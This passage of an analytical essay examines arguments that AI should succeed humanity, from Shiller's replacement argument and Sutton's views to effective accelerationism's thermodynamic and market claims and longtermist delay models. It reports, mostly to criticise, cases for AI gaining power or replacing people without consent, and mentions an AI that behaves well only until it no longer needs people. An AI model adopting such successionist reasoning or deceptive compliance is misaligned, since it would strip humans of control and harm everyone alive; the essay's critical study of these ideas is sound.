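Shiller considers three objections to the thesis itself. Some people think that human imperfections give life its depth. He replies that designers could give their creations obstacles too, and that humans are unlikely to have ended up with the right amount of misery. Others would rather cure humanity's failings than replace it, but he expects this to be harder than starting afresh, and improved humans would still need food and space. Still others value diversity, and he answers that artificial creatures could vary more than people do, and that a token number of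 humans could live on in small communities. This last concession gives up extinction, so the remaining dispute is about how many people there should be and what share of the Earth they should keep.

The second premise assumes a solution to the problem of giving an AI the goals its builders intend. Engineers train a modern AI and then test it to find out what traits it has, rather than picking those traits from a list. Shiller can fairly reply that his argument applies only once that problem is solved. He also allows sceptics to read the argument as a reason to reject one of its premises.

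### Whether the successors would feel anything

Shiller thinks it is very reasonable to doubt that anyone could know whether an artificial mind was conscious. How much this doubt counts against replacement depends on how one treats risk. Suppose the Earth could support either 10 billion people whose lives are worth 50 points each, or 100 billion artificial creatures whose lives are worth 90 each. The totals are 500 billion and 9,000 billion. Multiplying the second total by the probability that the creatures are conscious favours replacement unless that probability is below about 5.6 per cent. With equal numbers of creatures and people, the threshold would be about 56 per cent.

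So moderate doubt doesn't defeat the argument for somebody who only maximises expected well-being. But that calculation leaves out the chance to learn more before deciding. If the machines are 70 per cent likely to be conscious, replacement carries a 30 per cent risk of a world where nobody feels anything, with nobody left to regret the mistake. People could study consciousness first and lose only the years they spent waiting. *Epistle to the Successor*, a text on the Effective Altruism Forum that addresses a future AI, uses similar reasoning to ask the AI to spare humanity, because it will know much more later and may then discover reasons to want people around. The reasoning applies at least as well to people deciding now, who know less than such an AI would.

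Shiller's best evidence for machine consciousness is also hard to reconcile with his second premise. He suggests that if engineers copied the function of neurons and assembled the copies into the right structures, the result would act as we do, and we would be under pressure to think that it felt as we do. This is plausible for a close copy of a human brain, but Shiller wants creatures without human failings, and the more engineers redesign the mind, the less its resemblance to ours can serve as evidence that it is conscious.

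The astrophysicist Martin Rees takes a conditional view, stated in the title of his interview on Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. But consciousness would not be enough to justify stepping aside, since a conscious mind can be miserable or cruel.

### Consent

Voluntary replacement is harder than Shiller suggests. Suppose that 99 per cent of 8 billion people decided to have no children, while the other 1 per cent had 2.5 children per couple and brought them up to want the same. The population would fall to about 80 million, then grow by a quarter each generation and pass 8 billion again after 21 generations, or a little over 600 years. Humanity would die out voluntarily only if almost everybody agreed and kept agreeing. Otherwise somebody would have to stop the remaining families from having children or deprive them of the resources to raise them,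 and Shiller rejects force.

Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. But if no organisation speaks for humanity, as he claims in the first step of his argument, nobody can consent on its behalf, and the most intelligent beings could gain power whether or not anyone agreed. Jan Kulveit (2025) objects in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery.

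Some successionists doubt that people need to fear force from AIs. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports on a 2023 discussion in which Sutton proposed treating some AIs more like citizens than tools. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But humans have driven hundreds of species to extinction, often without meaning to. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio accused Sutton and Google co-founder Larry Page of "playing dice with humanity's future". Bengio wanted governments to criminalize building AI systems that could overpower people and were designed to have their own self-interest.

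Even if everyone alive consented to human extinction, that might not justify it. Kulveit thinks people today have no right to make that decision for everyone who might have lived later. This is in some tension with the common view that couples may choose not to have children, but a couple's choice, unlike extinction, leaves other families free to continue.

### Attachment to human beings

Shiller compares attachment to our own species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. According to Vox, Page made the same charge in 2015 when he called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for opposing a takeover by digital minds. The charge is fair against anyone who would torture a conscious machine because it was made of silicon, but a person can give a machine's pain full moral weight and still not want humanity to end.

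Most parents would refuse to exchange their daughter for a happier child, and few people would call this prejudice, because parents love their daughter herself and not the amount of well-being she contains. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep particular valuable things even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. If he is right, Shiller's comparison of well-being leaves out a reason to preserve human languages, friendships and places. This reason has limits, since love for one's own family does not justify robbing the neighbours. But declining to create artificial creatures takes nothing from them, because they never exist.

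Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, goes further and argues that value is always value to someone, so there is no cosmic standpoint from which humanity could turn out to be worth less than its successors. This counters Faggella's appeal to cosmic questions, but machines that could value things would presumably value themselves. Her argument therefore puts humans and such machines on an equal footing.

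Attachment to human life can even be a reason to make artificial minds. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that they could make our lives more meaningful by contributing to a "collective afterlife", the continuation of human-like lives after we die. A cancer researcher or a composer may care about her work partly because others will carry it on, and artificial offspring could be among them. The argument does not require them to replace human successors.

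### Enhancement, uploading and coexistence

Several futures that people call "posthuman" do not involve replacement. Enhancement changes living people with drugs, implants or edited genes, and they normally remain the same people afterward. Some guests at Faggella's symposium were transhumanists, who hope for very long lives and sharper minds. One biologist there wanted AI to direct a merger with humanity and expected only a select group to come through it, so everyone else would in effect be replaced.

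Uploading is harder to classify. Moravec imagines a robot surgeon that scans a patient's brain layer by layer, simulates each layer on a computer and removes the original. The completed simulation then wakes up in a new body. He thinks the patient survives because the pattern of her mind does. But if the surgeon had left the brain in place, there would be two people with her memories, and the one on the operating table would be unlikely to accept death just because the other was alive and well. Anyone who shares her reaction should count even a faithful upload as a successor to the patient.

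Coexistence would leave both human and machine minds in the world. In an interview with Faggella, *AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life*, former OpenAI interim chief executive Emmett Shear describes advanced AI as a new kind of cell that joins the tissue of life. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* compares better minds to a better forest. The commenter would be elated if a superb new forest existed somewhere, but would not replace every forest on Earth with it.

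Shiller's premise about scarce resources is much weaker than it looks. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. If artificial creatures could live in space, they could leave people the whole planet and give up almost nothing, so nearly all the benefit of creating them would be available without human extinction. Machines that did not care about people might still take the Earth, but Shiller's argument would not justify it.

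Coexisting with intelligent machines would raise its own moral problems. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that it would be extremely hard to create AI systems that deserve moral consideration without either endangering humanity or mistreating the systems. Controls that keep people safe might be a form of servitude for a conscious machine. One response is not to build such machines until people know how to treat them.

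People might also survive but give up control. In 2026 the research organisation Forethought set out a case for handing many important decisions to AIs that revise their values through careful philosophy. The case is that these AIs would decide much better than we do, and that locking in today's values would probably miss almost everything of value. Forethought also considers the objection that handing over these decisions would disenfranchise human beings. Someone could accept this case for trusting AIs' judgment and still think that replacing human beings would be a catastrophe.

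### A division among people who fear AI

Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, asked in 2018 "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" He uses "aligned" narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants, so an unaligned AI could be hostile, indifferent or admirable. If people fail to align a powerful system, it matters which kind they have built. Christiano suggested that "which AIs are good successors?" might be the most important question in moral philosophy at the time.

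Christiano does not share the confidence of Moravec or Sutton. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his remark that many people feel "we should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they choose to do". He thinks these people picture AIs as children, when they could as easily picture them as corporations. An automated soft-drinks company that spread through the galaxy in pursuit of profit might have no value.

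Christiano argues that some unaligned AI could still be a good successor, and he describes a deliberately implausible way to build one. Engineers simulate the Earth and restart the simulation until evolution produces a civilisation. Shortly before the civilisation reaches our level, they show it the real world and hand over control. Its members would not be trying to do what we want. But Christiano finds the golden rule compelling, and we would hope for the same generosity in their place. Before handing over control, he would test whether they would do the same if the positions were reversed.

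One reader objected that anyone who trusted this civilisation must be assuming that it shared our values on some level, in which case it was aligned in the sense that matters. The objection is largely right, but Christiano's question remains, because people choosing between a risk of extinction and a strange successor would still need to know how much of what they value had to survive in the successor.

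*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* goes further than Christiano and disputes the common assumption that a future under unaligned AI would be nearly worthless. It attributes this assumption to people imagining a paperclip maximiser. The post argues that a 70 per cent chance that unaligned AIs are conscious would not necessarily make humans the safer choice, because such AIs could also be more conscious than we are, and few humans try to maximise the world's well-being anyway. For a total utilitarian, who adds up well-being wherever it occurs, it concludes that the value of alignment work is very uncertain and perhaps neutral. It still finds alignment clearly beneficial for anyone who cares about the human species or about people now alive.

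The conclusion for total utilitarians depends on treating a lack of evidence as if it were evidence of rough balance. Christiano also stresses that what an AI wants matters more than what it experiences, because its wishes would shape everything that came after it. A blissful machine could fill the galaxy with factories in which nobody felt anything. The post shows that "AI safety" covers at least two aims, protecting human beings and protecting whatever is valuable, and that a person can hold one without the other.

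### Why successionist ideas spread

Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but he spends most of his essay explaining why it would spread anyway. People who build AI generally know the arguments that it could end in disaster, and they also want to see themselves as good. They may dread extinction and grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, and they may also have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better. These thoughts are uncomfortable to hold together. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves the discomfort, because it lets builders see the disaster as a triumph and themselves as heroes.

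Kulveit lists older ideas that people can recombine into such a belief, including disgust at human cruelty, the campaign to extend moral concern to animals, the image of machines as children and the conviction that history has a direction. Chatbots may also help spread it, since one that claims to be conscious can win sympathy and attention from its users.

He also accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, but acting on the bold claim that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. He would rather make people wiser first and leave the choice to them.

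Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that it is bad form to explain opponents' views psychologically before answering their arguments. He thought one could write much the same essay about AI safety. Another commenter offered an example, citing the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy believing in AI risk because it makes them feel they possess a momentous secret. Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't refute it, since people can believe true things for emotional reasons.

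Kulveit granted that he should have used several examples and said he had similar worries about the spread of belief in doom. But he defended his explanation by arguing that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes, and that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any view about the far future. His argument justifies some suspicion of a successionist who profits from building AI. It has little bearing on Shiller, a philosopher who states his premises one by one. Anyone who rejects Shiller's conclusion has to say which premise is false.

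## The argument from physics and markets

Guillaume Verdon and bayeslord, the founders of effective accelerationism, reach a conclusion close to the successionists', but they argue from thermodynamics and economics rather than from moral premises, as Shiller does. They think that nature already favours larger and cleverer civilisations, that markets are the best way to build them, and that people should stop slowing either down. The physical argument could fail without undermining the economic one, and vice versa.

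### From molecules to markets

Verdon, who left Google and founded the AI hardware company Extropic, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with bayeslord in July 2022.

1. Matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more of that energy and give it off as heat. The physicist Jeremy England, then at MIT, called this dissipative adaptation.
2. Living things are such forms. They copy themselves because more copies use up energy faster.
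3. Intelligence does quickly what evolution does slowly, by finding patterns that lead to more resources.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many people. Capitalism is a form of intelligence because it moves resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation.
5. People should help the process along and so follow the "will of the universe".

The argument is descriptive up to the step about capitalism, and it makes a recommendation only at the end. The descriptive part relies heavily on England's work, but England's claims are more modest than the ones accelerationists use them to support.

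### England's bound

*Statistical physics of self-replication* (England, 2013) derives the minimum entropy that anything must produce when it copies itself. Entropy is a logarithmic measure of how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same from outside. It rises when useful energy turns into waste heat, a process called dissipation.

A film of two molecules colliding still obeys the laws of physics if someone runs it backwards. A film of a bacterium dividing looks absurd backwards, because nobody has ever seen a bacterium turn into sugar and oxygen. England linked this one-way character to heat. For any sequence of molecular events in surroundings at temperature T,

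P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT)

where Q is the heat released and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. He then averaged over all the ways in which a system with one replicator can become a system with two. In a short time dt, a replicator copies itself with probability g dt, and the new copy falls back into its ingredients with probability d dt. The dt cancels, which leaves

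entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g/d)

in units of k.

If a replicator copies itself ten billion times as fast as it falls apart, g/d is 10¹⁰ and the minimum is about 23 units. At room temperature that is roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about the energy a cell gets from splitting one molecule of its usual fuel, ATP.

The bound is only a minimum. If every taxi ride costs at least £3, it doesn't follow that the people who spend the most on taxis travel furthest. Four imaginary replicators show how little the minimum has to do with success.

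| Replicator | Copies per hour (g) | Decays per hour (d) | Net growth per hour | Minimum entropy per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 23.0 |
| Fast and fragile | 100 | 10⁻⁸ | 100 | 23.0 |
| Cheap and fragile | 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.9999 | 9.2 |
| Slow and durable | 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.01 | 27.6 |

The slow, durable replicator has the highest minimum heat output and grows the least. The fast one grows a hundred times as quickly as the standard one for the same minimum. England himself wrote that replicators can succeed by being simpler and quicker to wear out. One of his examples is an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour. He put the minimum heat for its copying reaction at about 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts so much longer that the same reaction would need to supply 16, so a DNA version could not copy itself at that speed.

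Even this reading may overstate what the bound shows. England defined d as the rate at which a copy reverts to the exact ingredients it came from, but a dead bacterium becomes waste, not the food it ate. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, also argues that d cannot be a fixed rate per replicator under this definition. In the simplest case, copying turns one replicator into two, so the reverse requires two replicators, and the rate of reversals grows with the square of the population.

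Kolchinsky applied the formula using the rate at which *E. coli* bacteria actually die, about 5 in 10,000 per generation. It gave a minimum of 7.6 units, whereas England had estimated that a dividing bacterium produces 3.3 × 10¹¹. The minimum is more than 40 billion times lower than that estimate, so biologists can learn nothing from it about how bacteria grow. This criticism does not undermine England's general relation between heat and irreversibility. Ruelle (2015) had rederived that relation by a different method in *Biology and nonequilibrium* and judged its physical basis serious.

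### Whether nature favours dissipation

Verdon and bayeslord need a much stronger result than a minimum amount of heat that replication must give off. They write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy. One passage in England's paper seems to support them. If two replicators are equally durable and equally well ordered, the one that gives off more heat has a higher maximum growth rate, and each extra unit of entropy multiplies that maximum by about 2.7. But a replicator may grow at any rate below its maximum, and most ways of giving off heat do not involve copying. A kettle, for example, gives off far more heat than a bacterium but does not replicate.

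The other exponential, in the formula for P(forwards) and P(backwards), compares a process with its own reversal, not with other things that might have happened. Suppose one process has a 90 per cent chance of happening and a 9 per cent chance of reversing, a ratio of 10. Another has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening and a one-in-a-billion chance of reversing, a ratio of a million. The second process dissipates six times as much, since ln(10⁶) is six times ln(10), but is 900 times less likely to happen. High dissipation makes a process hard to undo but doesn't make it happen. Burning petrol dissipates a lot of energy, for example, yet a sealed can of it can stand in a garage for years.

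England's group developed a further idea, dissipative adaptation, in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014). It concerns matter under a changing outside force, such as a vibration or varying light. The particles shuffle at random among arrangements, some of which absorb more energy from the force than others. The absorbed energy can carry the particles over a barrier into a new arrangement, and once they have lost that energy as heat, they can't easily go back. Over time the matter may come to look designed for that force.

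Energy absorption can rise even in matter that doesn't reproduce, but no law requires it to keep rising. For example, a singer's note can transfer enough energy to a wine glass to shatter it, after which the fragments hardly respond to the note.

Physicists disagree about how far the idea extends. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a review, presents the strongest version, in which systems tend to follow paths with higher dissipation. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls the idea "still somewhat controversial", and *The world beyond physics* (2022) praises its elegance but leaves open whether real organisms behave that way. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (Baiesi and Maes, 2017) provides the most direct evidence against a general rule. It examines models of the motors that move cargo inside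 cells, of daily biological clocks and of how senses adjust to a constant signal. In some conditions, each worked worse when it dissipated more.

So the physics doesn't support the first step of the argument in the general form that Verdon and bayeslord give it. Life needs a supply of energy and must produce entropy, but biologists knew that before 2013, and it is equally true of a bacterium, a monastery and a data centre.

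### From "is" to "ought"

Proving a trend would not show that anyone should serve it. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that a conclusion about what people ought to do doesn't follow from premises that only describe what happens. A reader commenting on the *Notes* illustrated the point with a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer, explaining that her death is the "will of the universe" and will return useful nitrogen to the soil.

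The universe's supposed goal also changes during the argument. At the start of the *Notes*, matter converts free energy into entropy, and by the end, civilisations convert it into "utility". These are very different, since a forest fire produces plenty of entropy but little utility. If dissipation were the goal, humanity's contribution would be negligible, because the sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses.

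Verdon's favourite measure of progress, the Kardashev scale, has a milder form of this problem. He wants humanity to climb the scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev devised to rank civilisations by the energy they command. Type I usually means energy equal to all the sunlight that reaches the civilisation's planet, and Type II means all the power of its star. Humanity uses roughly one 9,000th as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight, and would take some 460 years to reach Type I if its energy use grew by 2 per cent a year. The scale has some merit, because more energy has generally meant better lives for poor people. But it is based only on energy use, so replacing an old 60-watt bulb with a 10-watt LED that gives as much light counts as a step down.

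Verdon and bayeslord could make a better argument, and part of it is already in the *Notes*. They call life and intelligence a "very special state of matter" and say that maintaining it will require energy from beyond the Earth. Anyone who values conscious life and wants it to last has a reason to want energy, knowledge and eventually other planets. This argument avoids Hume's objection because it starts from a value. But then the moral reason comes from that value, not from thermodynamics, and the argument favours speed only where speed makes life more likely to last. Someone who thinks that rushing a technology might end life could accept the whole argument and still want to slow that technology down.

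Defenders can also say that societies that refuse to grow will lose to those that grow. That may be true, but it is a prediction about power, and Negarestani's reply to Land, that winning is not the same as being right, applies here too. *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, an essay that Andrew Pam reposted from Techdirt in 2025, objects that e/acc subordinates human dignity to a technological demand that it presents as inevitable. "Authoritarianism" is a strange charge against people who mostly want less government, but the essay's objection to the claim of inevitability is sound.

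Many sympathisers care less about the physics than about the optimism. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* calls accelerationism an overdue corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. The investor Joe Lonsdale, introducing an interview with Verdon, blames dystopian science fiction for souring people on technology. He argues that societies tend to work toward the stories they tell, which is a much more cheerful version of what the Warwick group called hyperstition. Optimism can be useful even when the reasons given for it are bad, but it is as compatible with building vaccines and railways as with building AI quickly.

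### The case for markets

The economic argument does not depend on this physics. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-wrote one of the first popular web browsers, made it in his October 2023 essay "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", where he lists Verdon's and bayeslord's pseudonyms among his "patron saints". Like Land, he treats prices as a computation that millions of people carry out together. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why the price rose.

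Verdon and bayeslord add an argument from biology. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the variance in fitness among its members. The same mathematics applies to firms. If half of an industry's capital grows at 2 per cent a year and half at 4, the average growth rate starts to rise by about 0.01 percentage points a year, as the faster-growing firms come to hold more of the capital. If the rates are 0 and 6 per cent, the average also starts at 3 per cent but rises nine times as fast. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that regulators slow learning when they make everybody do things the same way.

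They also doubt that regulators know enough to intervene well, because regulators rely on simple models of a complicated economy and information decays on its way up a hierarchy. They add that a corrupt or mistaken official at the top harms everyone below. These arguments are good against central planning but weaker against regulation in general. They also count against confidence in acceleration, since if nobody can predict how a chaotic system will respond to a new rule, its response to a new kind of mind is unpredictable too.

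A society must also survive the failures to learn from selection. A hundred restaurants can try a hundred menus, and the bad ones close. Selection doesn't suit an experiment whose failure could harm everybody at once, and the dispute between e/acc and its critics is largely about whether advanced AI is such an experiment.

### Harms that prices omit

A price reflects only costs that somebody has to pay. If a factory earns £10 million a year while its smoke does £15 million of damage to its neighbours, the profit encourages investors to build another, although each one makes society £5 million a year poorer. A tax equal to the damage would correct this incentive and leave the owners to decide whether to fit filters, change fuel or close. Hayek accepted that the price system does not deal with factory smoke or the harmful effects of deforestation, so his argument about tin is compatible with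 such a tax.

Some damage is too large for a tax or a lawsuit to correct. In a hypothetical case, a company worth £10 billion can earn £1 billion by releasing a system that has a 1 per cent chance of doing £10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £100 billion, but the owners can lose no more than their company, so their own expected loss is only £100 million and they will release the system. Real companies can also do more damage than they can pay for, and more competition does not close that gap.

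O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, more broadly criticize what they call e/acc's "blind faith in markets". They expect faster growth to outweigh any gain in efficiency, because people who learn to make goods with less energy usually make more goods. They want caps on total resource use and would treat AI as a commons. Their warning about this rebound is reasonable, but their claim that developing powerful AI in a growth economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth is less convincing. Engineers train models on text and particular tasks, not on national income, though commercial pressure does influence which tasks they choose.

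Andreessen would answer that growth repairs the damage it causes, since rich countries have cleaner air and water than they had in 1970. They do, but partly because of laws such as the American Clean Air Act, whereas his manifesto names sustainability and "trust and safety" among its enemies, as VentureBeat reported. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, makes a different complaint in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Effective obfuscation*. She argues that e/acc and EA both assume that an extremely powerful AI is close, which draws attention away from poorly paid data workers, biased algorithms and artists whose rights are eroding. People can worry about both, and the arrival of much more capable systems since she wrote has made the assumption look less fanciful, but the harms she lists still fall mostly on people outside the AI companies.

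### Whether slowing AI costs lives

Andreessen also argues that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls a form of murder. He is partly right. If an AI system would have found a treatment in 2030 and a new rule delays it to 2032, people whom the treatment would have saved will die in between, and nobody will know who they were. Drug regulators face the same problem, because newspapers report on the victims of a bad drug but not on those of a slow approval.

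Drug regulators weigh the deaths that delay causes against the deaths that caution prevents, but Andreessen counts only the first. He also treats AI as a single thing that a government either permits or delays. A rule could restrict systems that help people break into power stations while still allowing those that read X-rays. Longtermists have tried to quantify the harms and benefits of delay, and their results depend mostly on how large they think the risk of extinction is.

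Andreessen may not accept everything his use of the word "murder" implies. If failing to prevent a death is murder, then a rich person who doesn't buy malaria nets is also a murderer. Similar reasoning led many effective altruists to give away a tenth of their income, but e/acc drew the opposite lesson. Mother Jones quotes Verdon as saying that giving to charity "is a waste", since a charity does not grow by itself as a company does, and Andreessen as saying that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic".

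Andreessen supports this with the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that American innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations in the second half of the twentieth century, with most of the rest going to consumers. The estimate is a good reason to welcome innovation, but it is an average over past inventions, measured in economic output. Leaded petrol raised output, and the figure leaves out the damage that lead did to children's brains. The average also doesn't help a donor decide how to use £5,000 today, which is roughly what it costs to save a child's life with malaria nets. Mother Jones adds that people already have the tools to reduce child mortality and homelessness. The obstacle is usually money or politics, which a new form of intelligence might or might not change.

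### Who benefits from the loop

Verdon and bayeslord credit Land in a footnote with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and Andreessen borrows Land's phrase for technology and markets combined. All of them trust the feedback loop between profit and machines, but Land thinks that capital will discard human beings, while Andreessen writes that the "techno-capital machine works for us". Jones (2023) reports in *Fortune* that Andreessen expects a population of 50 billion or more, with people settled on other planets, and calls humanity "the apex predator".

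Andreessen can cite as evidence two centuries in which wages and life expectancy rose along with technology. He expects this to continue because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still hires the secretary, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing.

The principle guarantees that trade is worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that people will earn enough to live on. The surgeon hires help because her hours are limited. If a machine writes ten reports an hour, costs £1 an hour to run, and can be copied by anyone, nobody will pay a person more than 10p for the same report. Horses could still pull carts after the tractor arrived, but the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Unlike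 horses, people can vote and own shares, so what happens to them depends partly on whether they keep those powers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues fear that they won't, and Andreessen's manifesto gives no reason to think that a free market alone would protect them.

The *Notes* promise human beings even less. Verdon and bayeslord declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they don't care whether minds are biological. They think intelligence will have to leave biological bodies to reach the stars, and that working directly on this is among the best ways to help civilisation grow. They compare insisting on the human form to believing that the sun goes round the Earth. They add that we would not exist if every earlier species had feared evolving into something else, though earlier species could not have feared this and many of them are extinct.

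The *Notes* never say that humans should die out, and they attribute the posthuman position only to "parts of e/acc", naming Verdon as an example. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the transcript of an online conversation, Verdon describes his own outlook as having a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent". But the *Notes* also don't commit to humans surviving or keeping any share of the future, so nothing in them requires the population of 50 billion that Andreessen envisions to be human.

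A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls it a smear to say that Verdon would accept a murderous AI. The commenter reports that Verdon has said he doesn't expect one, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. This clears him of wanting a massacre, but it gives no reason to think one won't happen, since bad outcomes can still happen. It also doesn't rule out machines replacing people, because a trillion conscious machines might contain more consciousness than eight billion people.

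The *Notes* dismiss the danger that the machines might feel nothing. Verdon and bayeslord write that such "zombies" would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage against conscious minds. They offer no evidence for this, and there is some evidence against it. Chess programs beat every grandmaster and viruses have thrived for billions of years, though hardly anyone thinks either is conscious.

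The commenter attributes the whole disagreement to the belief that markets make AI systems behave well. Competition does punish faults that buyers notice. But, like the norms Negarestani relies on, it does little to constrain a system that behaves well only until it no longer needs people.

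## Longtermist models of faster progress and human survival

Longtermists and the founders of effective accelerationism both hope for an enormous future, and both expect AI to affect whether people get it more than any other technology will. They disagree about whose interests count, how likely AI is to kill everyone, and whether anyone can steer technology or only speed it up or slow it down. Philosophers and economists have built simple models of the choice between speed and safety, which help show how much each disagreement matters.

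### Astronomical waste

The classic longtermist paper on delay begins much as an accelerationist manifesto might. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) laments that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms" while nobody uses their energy. He supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars, and that 10¹⁰ people could live around each. If a life lasts about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster prevents more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers could run simulated human minds, the figure would be about 10²⁹ a second.

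Bostrom argues that anyone who wants there to be as many worthwhile lives as possible should put safety before speed, despite the seemingly overwhelming reason to hurry. A delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, a year's delay loses a billionth of the total. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point saves a hundredth of the total, or ten million years, so it would be worth waiting up to ten million years for that reduction.

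The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a year of happiness is worth the same whenever it occurs. If its value fell by 1 per cent for each year in the future, the whole future would be worth only about a hundred years of the present, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would justify about one year of delay. Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting, since a person's pain doesn't matter less because she was born later.

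The calculation also assumes that waiting is safe. Suppose that nuclear weapons and engineered diseases create a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and that advanced AI would remove this danger. Ten years of waiting would then add about one percentage point of risk, cancelling the one percentage point gained. Bostrom shows how much safety is worth, but the delay must also reduce the risk from AI, and a society could wait for decades without reducing it much.

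### Advancing history or changing its course

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), imagines a burst of progress that leaves science, the economy and moral understanding all one year ahead of where they would have been. This advances history but, unlike preventing extinction or improving the values that guide a civilisation, does not change its course.

Whether advancing progress by a year does any good depends on how humanity ends. If an asteroid will strike on a fixed date, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the final quality, which is probably much higher. But if humanity will destroy itself soon after inventing a terrible weapon, the advance also brings that invention forward, so people lose a year and gain nothing. Ord compares this second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener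 reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives the mathematics. Let v₀ be the value of a year now, v₁ the value of a year at the end, and δt the length of the advance. The total value of the future changes by roughly

(v₁ − v₀)δt if the end is fixed, and

−v₀δt if the end moves forward too.

If the final years are ten times as good as the present, advancing history by a year gains the value of nine present-day years when the date of humanity's end is fixed, and loses the value of one when the end also comes a year earlier. The expected gain and loss are equal if there is a 10 per cent chance that the date is fixed. Ord gives this example and considers it a promising way to rescue the case for progress.

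Even the favourable result, nine years' worth of value, is very small beside the ten million years that a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival could be worth, and it does not grow if humanity lasts longer. Advancing progress by a whole year would also be very hard. Ord thinks it might take something like a year's work by everyone alive.

Accelerationists usually promise a permanently faster rate of progress, which would compress history instead of shifting it earlier. If faster progress also brings humanity's end forward, a 1 per cent speed-up would take humanity through the same stages in 1 per cent less time, and about 1 per cent of the future's value would be lost. Ord also doubts that many inventions change the rate permanently. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only brought forward a change that others would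 have made later.

Ord calls himself an advocate of progress and does not claim that advancing it is bad. He objects that its defenders rely on a historical record of longer and richer lives, which can't show whether the same process is bringing the end of humanity closer. A civilisation that matures earlier would have more good years before a fixed end such as the death of the sun, as Verdon and bayeslord could point out, but an invention that killed everybody would prevent those years.

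### Counting only people now alive

The longtermist argument has little force for someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing. On this "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad because it kills everyone alive and spoils what they care about. Bostrom conceded in 2003 that someone with this view has a reason to want faster progress, because new medicine can save her only if it arrives before she dies.

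A rough calculation shows when delaying advanced AI would save lives. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73 per cent. If advanced AI would end these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths, while extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. The delay would therefore save lives on average only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.73 percentage points. Anyone who puts the total risk from AI below that figure can't justify even a one-year delay by this calculation. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent would need the delay to remove about a fourteenth of it.

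The calculation is greatly simplified. No AI could end all deaths as soon as it arrived, because drugs take years to test and people would still have accidents and fight wars. If it ended only half of them, the required reduction would halve. It would fall further if AI gave each dying person only ten more years, while extinction took forty years from everyone. But the calculation also leaves out improvements in the lives of people who were not about to die and other dangers that AI might remove, both of which would make delay more harmful.

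| Whose lives count, and what AI would do | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Everyone over the next billion years | 0.0000001 percentage points |
| The same, but AI would end a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.1 points |
| Everyone, with future value discounted by 1% a year | About 1 point |
| People alive now, if AI ended all deaths | 0.73 points |
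| People alive now, if AI ended half of all deaths | 0.37 points |
| People alive now, if AI gave each dying person ten more years | 0.18 points |

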